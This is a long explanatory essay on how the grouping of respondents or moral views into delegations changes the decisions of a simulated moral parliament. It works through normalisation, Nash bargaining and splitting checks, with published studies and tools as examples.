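If the denominations agree on 90% of decisions, this is 0.90, and normalising strengthens all the religion's preferences by about 5%. Its weighted preference for the ban is then 0.60 × 0.167 × 1.05, or about 0.11, compared with 0.40 for permission. The ban would win only if the denominations agreed on fewer than 4% of decisions.

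Under the broad version, merging still helps a religion, but on issues where its denominations agree. Suppose the denominations agree about half of all decisions, and the religion has 45% of the population instead of 60%, divided among them in the same proportions as before. Normalising now multiplies the merged religion's preferences by 1.39. When the denominations agree with each other and oppose the secular 55%, the merged religion wins by 0.63 to 0.55. As separate delegations, they would lose by 0.45 to 0.55.

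The members of both denominations already had full influence on the questions that divide the religion. They used it against each other, and the secular residents shouldn't lose other votes to compensate them for that. Normalising each respondent's scores before averaging avoids the problem here too. It also fits the method's purpose, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer the method for comparing people's preferences as well as moral theories.

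Variance also depends on how the surveyor lists the options. Listing an option twice counts its score twice in the variance but leaves the highest and lowest scores unchanged. The AI Alignment Forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* checks five normalisation methods against several conditions, and only range normalisation satisfies "cloning indifference". According to the post, that condition matters less if the options have weights, since the surveyor can then divide an option's weight between its copies.

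### Bargaining over the chance of a ban

A parliament that bargains could agree on a lottery in which a ban has probability *p*. Suppose each view values a lottery at its expected score and gets zero if the talks fail. The parliament then chooses the *p* that maximizes the weighted Nash product, which is the product of each view's gain raised to the power of its weight.

With three delegations, denomination A gains *p* and the other two views gain 1 − *p*. The parliament maximises

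p^0.35 × (1 − p)^0.25 × (1 − p)^0.40 = p^0.35 × (1 − p)^0.65

The logarithm of this product is 0.35 ln p + 0.65 ln(1 − p). It is highest where its slope is zero, which means 0.35/p = 0.65/(1 − p), so p = 0.35. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove the general result that when two theories disagree about two options, and the fallback gives each theory its worst outcome, each option's chance equals the credence in the theory that prefers it.

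If the surveyor merges the denominations and averages their scores, the religion values the lottery at 0.583p + 0.417(1 − p), or 0.417 + 0.167p. The product is now

(0.417 + 0.167p)^0.60 × (1 − p)^0.40

and the slope of its logarithm is

0.60 × 0.167 / (0.417 + 0.167p) − 0.40 / (1 − p)

At *p* = 0, the slope is 0.24 − 0.40 = −0.16. As *p* rises, the first term shrinks and the second grows, so the slope stays negative. The best value is therefore *p* = 0, which means no chance of a ban.

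If the surveyor normalises the averaged scores and keeps the fallback at zero, the religion's score for the lottery is *p*. The product becomes *p*^0.60 × (1 − *p*)^0.40, and the chance of a ban is 60%.

Averaging was harmless under summed scores, but here it reduces denomination A's chance from 35% to zero. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that maximising the weighted Nash product is the same as maximising the weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. A logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, so a separate delegation can never end up with nothing if a lottery could give every view something. Averaging before taking the logarithm removes this protection from denomination A. The merged religion still gains 0.417 when the shops open, but all of that gain belongs to denomination B.

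Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that their approach is robust to how one divides up moral theories. But their argument supports this only when credence is divided between "qualitatively identical copies" of a theory. It doesn't cover two denominations that want opposite things, where the same 60% of residents can produce a 35%, 0% or 60% chance of a ban, depending on whether and how their views are merged.

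### What happens if the talks fail

Normalising the merged religion's scores subtracts 0.417 from each and multiplies the results by six. The multiplication does not affect the Nash solution, a property called scale invariance that Kaczmarek and colleagues list among the conditions that lead to Nash's formula. The subtraction changes the solution because permission, which was 0.417 better for the religion than the fallback, becomes no better than the fallback. If the surveyor had rescaled the fallback too, it would have moved from 0 to −2.5, and the chance of a ban would have stayed at zero.

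Bargaining theorists call the fallback the disagreement point. For moral theories, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, there is no obvious fact about what would happen without an agreement, because the bargaining is only a metaphor. They find none of the possible fallbacks uniquely compelling. With the shops, the choice determines what merging does:

| Fallback | Chance of a ban with separate denominations | Chance of a ban with merged, averaged denominations |
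|---|---|---|
| An outcome that every respondent scores at zero | 35% | 0% |
| Each view gets the worse of the two policies, by its own scores | 35% | 60% |
| A lottery in which each view's chance of deciding equals its weight | 35% | 60% |
| Existing law continues, and permits opening | 0% | 0% |
| Existing law continues, and bans opening | 100% | 100% |

When each view's fallback is its own worst policy, the religion's fallback is permission, at 0.417. Its gain from a lottery is then 0.167*p*, which gives the same answer as a gain of *p* because of scale invariance. A surveyor who chose this fallback would get the effect of normalisation without intending it.

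Even when any delegation can block a change to the existing law, merging views can change the outcome by removing a veto. Suppose the law bans shops from opening, denomination A supports the ban, and the larger denomination B opposes it. With its own delegation, A would veto opening. If A and B were merged into one religion, their shared delegation would agree to opening because it would prefer that on average, and the shops would open.

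The people the parliament represents may also find a lottery unacceptable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a donor who is torn between fighting poverty and helping animals. If value on each theory is proportional to the money its cause gets, splitting the donation is equivalent under the Nash solution to tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it. They doubt that people who want to split a donation would be just as happy with the coin. The parliament could instead adopt the lottery's most likely option, as one proposal from Kaczmarek and colleagues recommends. The town would then permit opening if the denominations bargained separately, and ban it if the surveyor merged and normalised them.

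### When a compromise makes the grouping matter less

Suppose the town could also let shops open only in the afternoon, and every respondent scores this option at 0.7. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt analyse a case with the same scores and find that the Nash solution chooses the compromise outright whenever each side has between 30% and 70% of the credence. In the town, support for the ban is 35% with separate denominations and 60% with a merged bloc that follows its majority, so afternoon opening wins either way. It also wins if the bloc averages its scores and the fallback is zero.

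If people scored afternoon opening at 0.6 instead, it would win outright only if each side had at least 40%. With the denominations separate, the Nash solution would be a lottery with an 87.5% chance of afternoon opening and a 12.5% chance of unrestricted opening. If the surveyor merged them and followed the majority, afternoon opening would be certain. The grouping would still matter, but much less than when the only choices are a ban and permission.

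Combining several decisions can also create a compromise. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality, and these are the scores:

| Combined choice | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
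|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, she should toss a fair coin both times. If she bargains over both together, she should let the two die and reduce extinction risk, provided the fallback is each theory's worst outcome among the options that aren't worse than some alternative under both theories. This follows each theory's recommendation on the decision that matters most under that theory.

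A merged bloc can miss the same compromise. Suppose its larger branch, with 35 delegates, has the utilitarian scores, and its smaller branch, with 25, has the common-sense scores. If the bloc takes a majority vote on each question, the larger branch wins both, even though it cares little about one of them. The result is worth 10 to the larger branch and −10 to the smaller one, an average of 1.7 per delegate. If the bloc instead averaged its delegates' scores for each of the four combinations, it would choose the one worth 9 to everybody. A surveyor who merges views therefore needs to know how strongly people feel about each question, as well as which answer they prefer.

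Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat Jenny's case as an objection to bargaining, because the answer bargaining gives depends on which decisions are grouped together. Considering every decision at once would be impractical, and any smaller set seems arbitrary. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem if both theories regard Jenny's two decisions as independent. A surveyor who uses bargaining therefore has to choose how to divide the decisions as well as the respondents.

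### Is merging worth it?

Merging has practical benefits. Combining twenty delegations into five reduces the number of pairs that might negotiate from 190 to ten. The shorter delegate list is also easier for the public to check. A small branch might lack the developed body of teaching that a broad view may have, which helps a simulated delegate respond to questions the survey didn't ask.

But a merged delegate isn't necessarily more coherent. In this example, averaging produced a mild preference of 0.583 to 0.417 that none of the residents hold. Majority voting inside a bloc can be worse, because it can give a single delegation the same cycles as My Favourite Option. Newberry and Ord concede that a whole parliament can have such cycles and call them a major theoretical defect. The Nash formula can't apply to a delegation with such a cycle, because it requires every party to have a consistent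 ranking with numerical scores. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say they don't know how to adapt their approach to theories without that structure.

The statistical argument for merging is stronger. When branches are alike, merging them makes a mistaken position much less likely. Suppose 60% of a small branch's members favour a policy, but the survey includes only ten of them. There is about a 17% chance that most of the ten oppose it, and a 20% chance of a tie. If the surveyor merges ten such branches, for a total of 100 respondents, the chance that most of them oppose the policy falls below 2%.

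Merging views that disagree can make the decision less reliable. If a random survey of the town had only 100 respondents, there would be about a 9% chance that members of denomination B outnumbered members of denomination A, and the merged religion would then support permission instead of the ban. The chance that fewer than half of all respondents favoured permission would be about 0.1%. The merged religion's position is more likely to change with the sample because it depends on a smaller difference between two smaller groups.

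When the parliament sums respondents' scores, merging views doesn't reduce noise. The weighted total is the same whether the surveyor adds the scores by denomination, by religion or one person at a time, so errors in small branches affect it no more than they would in a merged group. Noise becomes a reason to merge when the decision rule requires a separate position for each branch, as majority voting and bargaining do.

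Even then, the surveyor can use partial pooling, a compromise between merging the branches and fully separating them. It moves each branch's estimated scores towards the average for the broader view, and moves them further when the branch has fewer respondents. A branch with ten respondents would get most of its estimate from that average, while the scores of Denomination B, with about 250 respondents in a survey of 1,000, would barely move. Pooling doesn't change a branch's weight, but it can misrepresent a small branch that is unusual. If such a branch could affect a decision, the surveyor should interview more of its members.

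Separate delegations are the better default for branches that disagree about decisions the parliament will face. If the list of delegations has to be shorter, averaging the branches is safe when the parliament sums scores, as long as the surveyor doesn't normalise afterwards. Under Nash bargaining, even averaging can leave a large denomination with nothing, so in that case the denominations should bargain separately.

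## Check a delegate list before using it

Separate delegations are safer for branches that disagree, but a surveyor can't tell from a delegate list which disagreements will affect decisions. To find out, the surveyor has to run the parliament many times on a set of test decisions, changing one thing at a time:

1. Write down the grouping rule before seeing what the parliament decides.
2. Split each view into two identical halves and confirm that no decision changes.
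3. Rerun the parliament at every grain that someone could reasonably defend.
4. Resample the respondents and repeat the grouping.
5. Publish the decisions that changed.

The order of the checks matters because each one helps explain the results of the next. If splitting a view into identical halves doesn't change the outcome but dividing it into denominations does, the likely cause is disagreement between the denominations or noise in the survey. Resampling then helps tell these apart.

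### Fix the rule, then split the views

The written rule should cover which questions form the groups, how to choose the number of groups, how members' answers become a delegate's preferences, and how the parliament decides. It should also list the test decisions and the coarser and finer groupings to try. If the surveyor changes the rule after seeing the results, those results do not count as a test of the new rule. The new rule then needs testing on fresh decisions and respondents, which is easy if the surveyor set some aside at the start.

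For the splitting check, the surveyor randomly divides a view's respondents between two new views, each with half the original weight. The surveyor copies the original view's preferences to both, because preferences worked out separately from each half's answers could differ by chance and change a decision even if the rule is sound.

The surveyor should split one view at a time. If every view has equal seats, splitting them all at once leaves each view's share unchanged and hides the problem. It is also worth trying parts of several sizes, because splitting a view in half may not reveal the effect of an entry threshold. A view with 45% of the population passes a 12% threshold whole or in halves, but not in four equal parts.

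If a decision changes, some part of the procedure depends on the number or size of the views. The surveyor should change that part, for example by making seats proportional to population or removing a threshold. Regrouping the respondents until the original decision returns would not fix the procedure.

Delegates simulated by language models may decide differently each time, so the surveyor first needs to know how much the unsplit parliament's decisions vary between runs. If it chooses a hospice in 80 of 100 runs and the split version does so in 74, the difference could easily be chance, but a fall to 50 is unlikely to be.

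### A parliament that counted utilitarianism three times

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, set weights in a way that would fail the splitting check. They used data from the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey in which people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. They scored 51,122 people, who had each answered all 13 dilemmas, on how often their choices clearly followed each of these principles:

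- save the most lives, including animals' lives
- save the most human lives
- save the most years of human life
- sacrifice the car's passengers rather than pedestrians
- do the same, but if that is impossible, don't swerve
- save pedestrians who are crossing legally.

They then averaged the scores over the whole population and divided 100 delegates among the principles in proportion to those averages. The first three principles are all versions of utilitarianism, and a choice that saves five people instead of one may count towards all three.

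Suppose all six principles had the same average score, so each had one-sixth of the delegates, or 17%. If the researchers had listed the last principle twice, the two copies together would have had two-sevenths, or 29%, even though nobody had chosen differently. To avoid this, they could have given utilitarianism a single total and divided it among its three versions.

The study's votes came from the principles' delegates rather than respondents' own rankings, even though the study is about using the Borda count for people's preferences. Delegates gave each option 1, 0 or −1 points, using 0 when their principle had no clear verdict. With only two options, this differs from majority voting mainly in how it treats unclear cases.

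Kuilman and colleagues judged the rules by how many of the six principles each decision respected. Borda seemed to do well on average, but they declined to claim that it was significantly better than majority voting or My Favourite Theory. They warned that the results depend heavily on how one formulates the principles, and that they could have added "sub-theories". These would have changed both the delegates and the measure of success, since a decision that respects three versions of utilitarianism already scores three points.

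### Change the grain and resample

For a religious population, the defensible levels of grouping might be religion, tradition and denomination. For statistical clusters, they would include using a few more or a few fewer groups than the surveyor chose. One run should give every respondent a separate vote, as a benchmark without groups. This is easiest if the questionnaire asks about some of the test decisions directly.

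If a delegate list passes the splitting check but a decision still changes with how finely respondents are grouped, a delegation is probably voting against the views of many of the people it represents. The surveyor can divide that group or let its delegates vote in the same proportions as its members.

To resample, the surveyor draws 1,000 names at random from the 1,000 respondents, returning each name before drawing the next. Some people will appear more than once and others not at all. The surveyor then groups the new sample, recalculates the weights and reruns the decisions, repeating the whole process several hundred times. Each sample needs its own grouping because keeping the original groups would hide any uncertainty about them.

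If 520 of 1,000 respondents favour a policy and each has one vote, the policy will win in about 89% of resamples. If a decision changes often across resamples, the survey is too small to settle it under that rule. The surveyor can interview more people, especially in groups whose position keeps changing, or choose a rule that depends less on narrow majorities within groups. Resampling can't reveal a badly worded question or a group that the survey never reached.

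### Publish the decisions that flip

The earlier town, where 35% of residents belonged to denomination A, 25% belonged to denomination B and 40% were secular, could publish a record like the one below. Its official list has three delegations, and each votes as a bloc for what most of its members want. Both denominations want public money for faith schools, and secular residents oppose it. In each denomination, 52% favour scooters in parks, as do 40% of secular residents.

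| Decision | Official list | One religious delegation | One vote per respondent | Resamples that match the official result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public money for faith schools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Over 99% |
| Shops open on the day of rest | Yes | No | Yes | Over 99% |
| Scooters in parks | Yes | Yes | No | About 55% |

The town can let the shops open with some confidence, because only the merged delegation opposes it, and that delegation overrides denomination B. The scooter result is more troubling, because scooters win by 60 seats to 40 with or without the merger, but respondents oppose them by 528 to 472. The scooters' win depends on two narrow majorities, and either could easily disappear in another sample. Without the benchmark and the resampling, the town might have been reassured by the agreement between the two delegate lists.

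If coarser and finer groupings are equally defensible but lead to different decisions, the survey doesn't settle the matter. The developer could look for an option that wins at every level of grouping, or refer the decision to people. The published record should also give the total number of decisions tested and describe the ones that changed. In the commuter study, changing the number of classes affected only 1.7% of choices, but even that small a share of a parliament's decisions could include every one in which lives were at stake.

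### Testing grain in the Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has a Moral Parliament Tool that simulates how a parliament would divide money among charitable projects. Users choose the worldviews, give each a number of delegates, and pick a decision rule. Each worldview has numerical scores for questions such as how much animals matter, how much future people matter and how much risk is acceptable.

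The researchers used the tool to model effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In a 2019 survey, 67% of them identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology. Among the utilitarians, 58% leaned towards classical utilitarianism, which weighs pleasure and pain equally, and 25% towards negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering. The survey didn't show exactly how to divide them further, so the researchers used their judgement. They gave the most delegates to two worldviews that value present and future people equally, and fewer to versions that avoid risk or prioritise people alive now.

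They then compared decision rules with the same delegates. My Favourite Theory favoured large projects to protect the long-term future, ranked-choice voting (instant run-off) gave everything to shrimp welfare, and three other rules spread the money widely.

How the modellers divided the utilitarians could also matter. Classical utilitarians are 39% of the community and negative utilitarians 17%, according to the survey. If the modellers had split the classical utilitarians equally into three worldviews, each would have had 13%, and My Favourite Theory would have followed the negative utilitarians. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to the tool's decision rules, acknowledges that dividing theories finely can leave the favourite with very little credence.

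Users can test such changes, but they have to make them by hand. They can edit a worldview's scores on the website, but Rethink Priorities directs them to a spreadsheet to add new worldviews. For the splitting check, a user would copy a worldview in the spreadsheet under a new name and split its delegates evenly between the two versions. If the worldview has an odd number of delegates, the user would first double every worldview's delegates.

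A rule can pass this check and still be sensitive to grain. One of the tool's rules, maximin, chooses the allocation whose lowest score under any worldview is highest. Adding an identical copy of a worldview can't change that lowest score. But separating out a small branch under which the current winner scores very low may change the result, even if the branch has only one delegate, because maximin ignores how many delegates a worldview has.

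The effect on bargaining is harder to predict. The guide suggests that compromises may be more common when worldviews are divided into families of similar views, because those views share more values. But the tool's version of Nash bargaining requires every party to gain from a deal, so each new branch that disagrees is another party that can refuse.

### Seat respondents instead of views

The surveyor could avoid grouping by giving each respondent a delegate, or by choosing respondents at random to fill a smaller parliament. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues adapt the tool by giving every participant the same number of delegates, so a worldview that three people share gets three times as many as a worldview held by one. Someone evenly torn between two worldviews can have one delegate for each, as long as everyone else also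 gets two. The researchers expect a menu of established moral theories to be too coarse for many people, and suggest letting participants set their own scores.

They also describe Lee and colleagues' earlier system for distributing donated food. It learned a model of each participant from their choices between pairs of options, then combined the models' rankings by Borda count. This is much closer to using Borda on people's own preferences than the Moral Machine study was. The learned models predicted participants' later choices better than rules the participants had written themselves, and participants preferred the models.

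A parliament of survey respondents still needs a decision rule. Clatterbuck and colleagues simulated six people with different worldviews dividing a grant for fighting COVID-19. Borda selected a campaign to encourage vaccination, while maximising expected choiceworthiness allocated the whole grant to research on a new vaccine. My Favourite Theory produced no result because all six worldviews had the same number of delegates.

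The main drawbacks are computation, noise and intelligibility. Counting 1,000 votes is easy, but 1,000 delegates negotiating in pairs can form 499,500 pairs, compared with ten for five delegations. A random sample of 100 delegates reduces this to 4,950 pairs but adds noise. If 52% of the population favours a policy, there is about a 31% chance that most of the sample opposes it, and a 7% chance of a tie. In a random jury of 30, a view held by 2% of people has a 55% chance of getting no seat.

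A long list of individuals is also hard for the public to check, and publishing each delegate's votes could reveal a respondent's private opinions. Publishing only the totals for each religion or political group would reveal less.

### Freedman's simulated juries

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) tested a parliament of individual delegates using simulated people. In her design, a language model proposes several answers to a question, a jury of models, each representing one person, ranks them, and a voting rule selects the winner. The jury models all score answers on the same few features and differ only in how much weight they give each one. A developer can therefore add new people as opinions change without retraining the whole system.

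She invented populations for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries that differed in how much they valued care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The system estimated each simulated person's six weights from their comparisons of 20 pairs of answers. The estimated models correctly predicted which answer the person would prefer in 86% to 91% of pairs of new answers. Real people would probably be harder to predict, because the simulated ones followed the same kind of formula that the system was fitting.

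Juries of 30 then chose among ten answers to each of three questions. Freedman drew 200 juries from each century and 200 mixed juries, and compared four rules: plurality voting, instant run-off, Borda and Copeland's method, which selects the answer that wins the most head-to-head votes. The most frequent winner was the same under all four rules in seven of nine cases for juries from a single century, but in only one of three for mixed juries. The table gives the mixed juries' most frequent winners and the percentage of juries that chose them.

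| Question | Plurality | Instant run-off | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should women have equal rights? | No, God set men above women (55%) | Same as plurality (67%) | Give them the vote for their war work (66%) | Same as Borda (66%) |
| Should the husband head the household? | Yes, he rules it as a king rules his realm (47%) | Same as plurality (41%) | Yes, he earns the final say by providing (70%) | Same as Borda (80%) |
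| Should the state try witches? | Yes (63%) | Yes (88%) | Yes (93%) | Yes (81%) |

Freedman suggests that the voting rule may matter more when jurors are more diverse, but her results only partly support this. The 20th-century jurors disagreed almost as much as the mixed ones did, with an average correlation of 0.08 or 0.09 between their rankings, yet the four rules agreed on all three questions. Among the single-century juries, the rules disagreed only twice, both times with 21st-century jurors, whose rankings were more alike (correlations of 0.40 and 0.49). Freedman says the experiment is too small to support general conclusions about when the rule matters.

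The percentages also show that the result depends on which 30 people serve. Under instant run-off, the most frequent answer to the marriage question won in only 41% of mixed juries, so most juries from the same population chose a different answer.

Larger juries would help, but with six weights per person, it takes more than 32 times as many jurors to halve Freedman's bound on the expected gap between the jury's range of values and the population's. Halving the typical error in the level of support for a single policy takes only four times as many. Keeping jurors from earlier surveys makes the jury larger, but their values may be out of date.

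Freedman set the populations' values by hand, so the experiment can't show how people in those centuries would have voted. She notes that the winner in a homogeneous century follows largely "by construction". Her 20th-century juries supported witch trials under every rule. Most people who reject witch trials today don't believe in witchcraft, and weights on purity and authority can't represent that disbelief. A surveyor should therefore compare each delegate's votes with its respondent's answers to questions that the system didn't use to build the delegate.

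The mixed juries also reintroduce grouping, because each century gets ten of the 30 seats. If someone divided the 16th century into traditionalists (75% of its simulated population) and reformists (25%), then seated all four groups equally, the 16th century's share of the jury would rise from one-third to one-half. Its traditionalists would keep their one-quarter of the seats, its reformists would go from one-twelfth to one-quarter, and the other two centuries would each fall from one-third to one-quarter.

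Giving each group the same number of delegates is reasonable for a demonstration, but with a real survey, each group should get seats in proportion to its population. Drawing exactly that many delegates from each group then reduces noise, and splitting a group doesn't change anyone's expected share, apart from rounding.

### Fix each bloc's total with nested weights

Another remedy keeps the groups but sets their weights in two stages. The surveyor fixes the total for each broad bloc, then divides it among the bloc's branches:

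weight of a branch = weight of its bloc × the branch's share of the bloc

If religion has half the seats, its denominations share that half however many there are, so religion doesn't gain seats when a denomination splits in two.

The surveyor still has to decide what counts as a bloc. Suppose 400 of 1,000 respondents are secular, 500 belong to one religion and 100 to another.

| Weights | Secular respondents | Larger religion | Smaller religion |
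|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Two equal blocs, secular and religious | 50% | 41.7% | 8.3% |
| Three equal blocs | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Secular respondents have half the weight when the only other bloc is "religion", but a third when the list names two religions. With three equally weighted blocs, each member of the smaller religion has five times the influence of a member of the larger one. So although nested weights stop a branch from gaining weight by splitting, it can still gain weight if the surveyor makes it a separate bloc.

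Nesting makes no difference if the blocs' totals are population shares. A denomination with 20 of its religion's 45 percentage points gets 45% × 20/45 = 20%, the same weight it would have without nesting. Nested weights are useful when the surveyor has another reason to fix the totals, such as an agreement to give several countries equal power regardless of population.

They also don't fix a rule that follows the largest single view, because splitting a bloc still makes each of its views smaller. The surveyor could choose the largest bloc and then follow its largest branch, but that could give control to a small minority of the population.

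If a survey is meant to represent people equally, weighting each view by its share of the population is better than giving every view an equal bloc. A parliament that only votes or adds up scores can seat every respondent. If it has to bargain, a shorter list of views is more practical, and the respondents' own votes can be used to check its decisions.

### Strategic splitting

So far the surveyor has split the groups, but a group that knows the rules might deliberately split itself. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Rethink Priorities quotes, argues that tactical voting is no problem when a parliament represents one person's moral uncertainty, because theories are not agents and can't hide their preferences, but respondents and religious leaders can hide theirs. A church could register its regional branches as separate denominations, or ask its members to give different answers to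 a survey question about their affiliation.

If a view divides into *k* equal branches that continue to agree, its power changes as follows:

| Rule | Power before | Power after | Example with four branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal seats for *n* views | 1/*n* | *k*/(*n* + *k* − 1) | 20% of seats becomes 50% if there were five views |
| At least one seat for each view | Its proportional seats | At least *k* seats | 2 seats become 4 |
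| Square-root votes for a view with budget *w* | √*w* | √(*kw*) | Its votes double |
| One vote per respondent | Its number of members | Its number of members | No change |

Equal speaking turns and a Nash product with equal exponents also reward splitting. Once one group has split, the others have a reason to copy it. If all five views in the equal-seats example split into four, each original view would again have 20% of the seats, but the parliament would have 20 delegations. Groups without leaders, such as people with no religion, would find it hardest to respond.

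Entry thresholds, D'Hondt rounding and following the largest view instead encourage groups to register as one view even when their members disagree. If a merged delegation follows its majority, the larger faction has another reason to merge with the smaller one.

Statistical clustering makes this kind of manipulation harder but doesn't prevent it. The project that wrote a constitution for Anthropic's chatbot had two opinion groups and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement. A 5% minority spread evenly over both groups could hardly lower a statement's score. If the minority voted so distinctively that the software put it in a third group of its own, its opposition would reduce the score almost to zero. Members could try to achieve this by coordinating their answers to unrelated questions.

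The surveyor should run the splitting check before announcing the rules, to see which of these incentives the procedure creates. Giving each respondent equal weight removes the reward for declaring new branches. A group could still gain by entering extra respondents, so the surveyor should choose participants at random and confirm that each is a real person who takes part only once.
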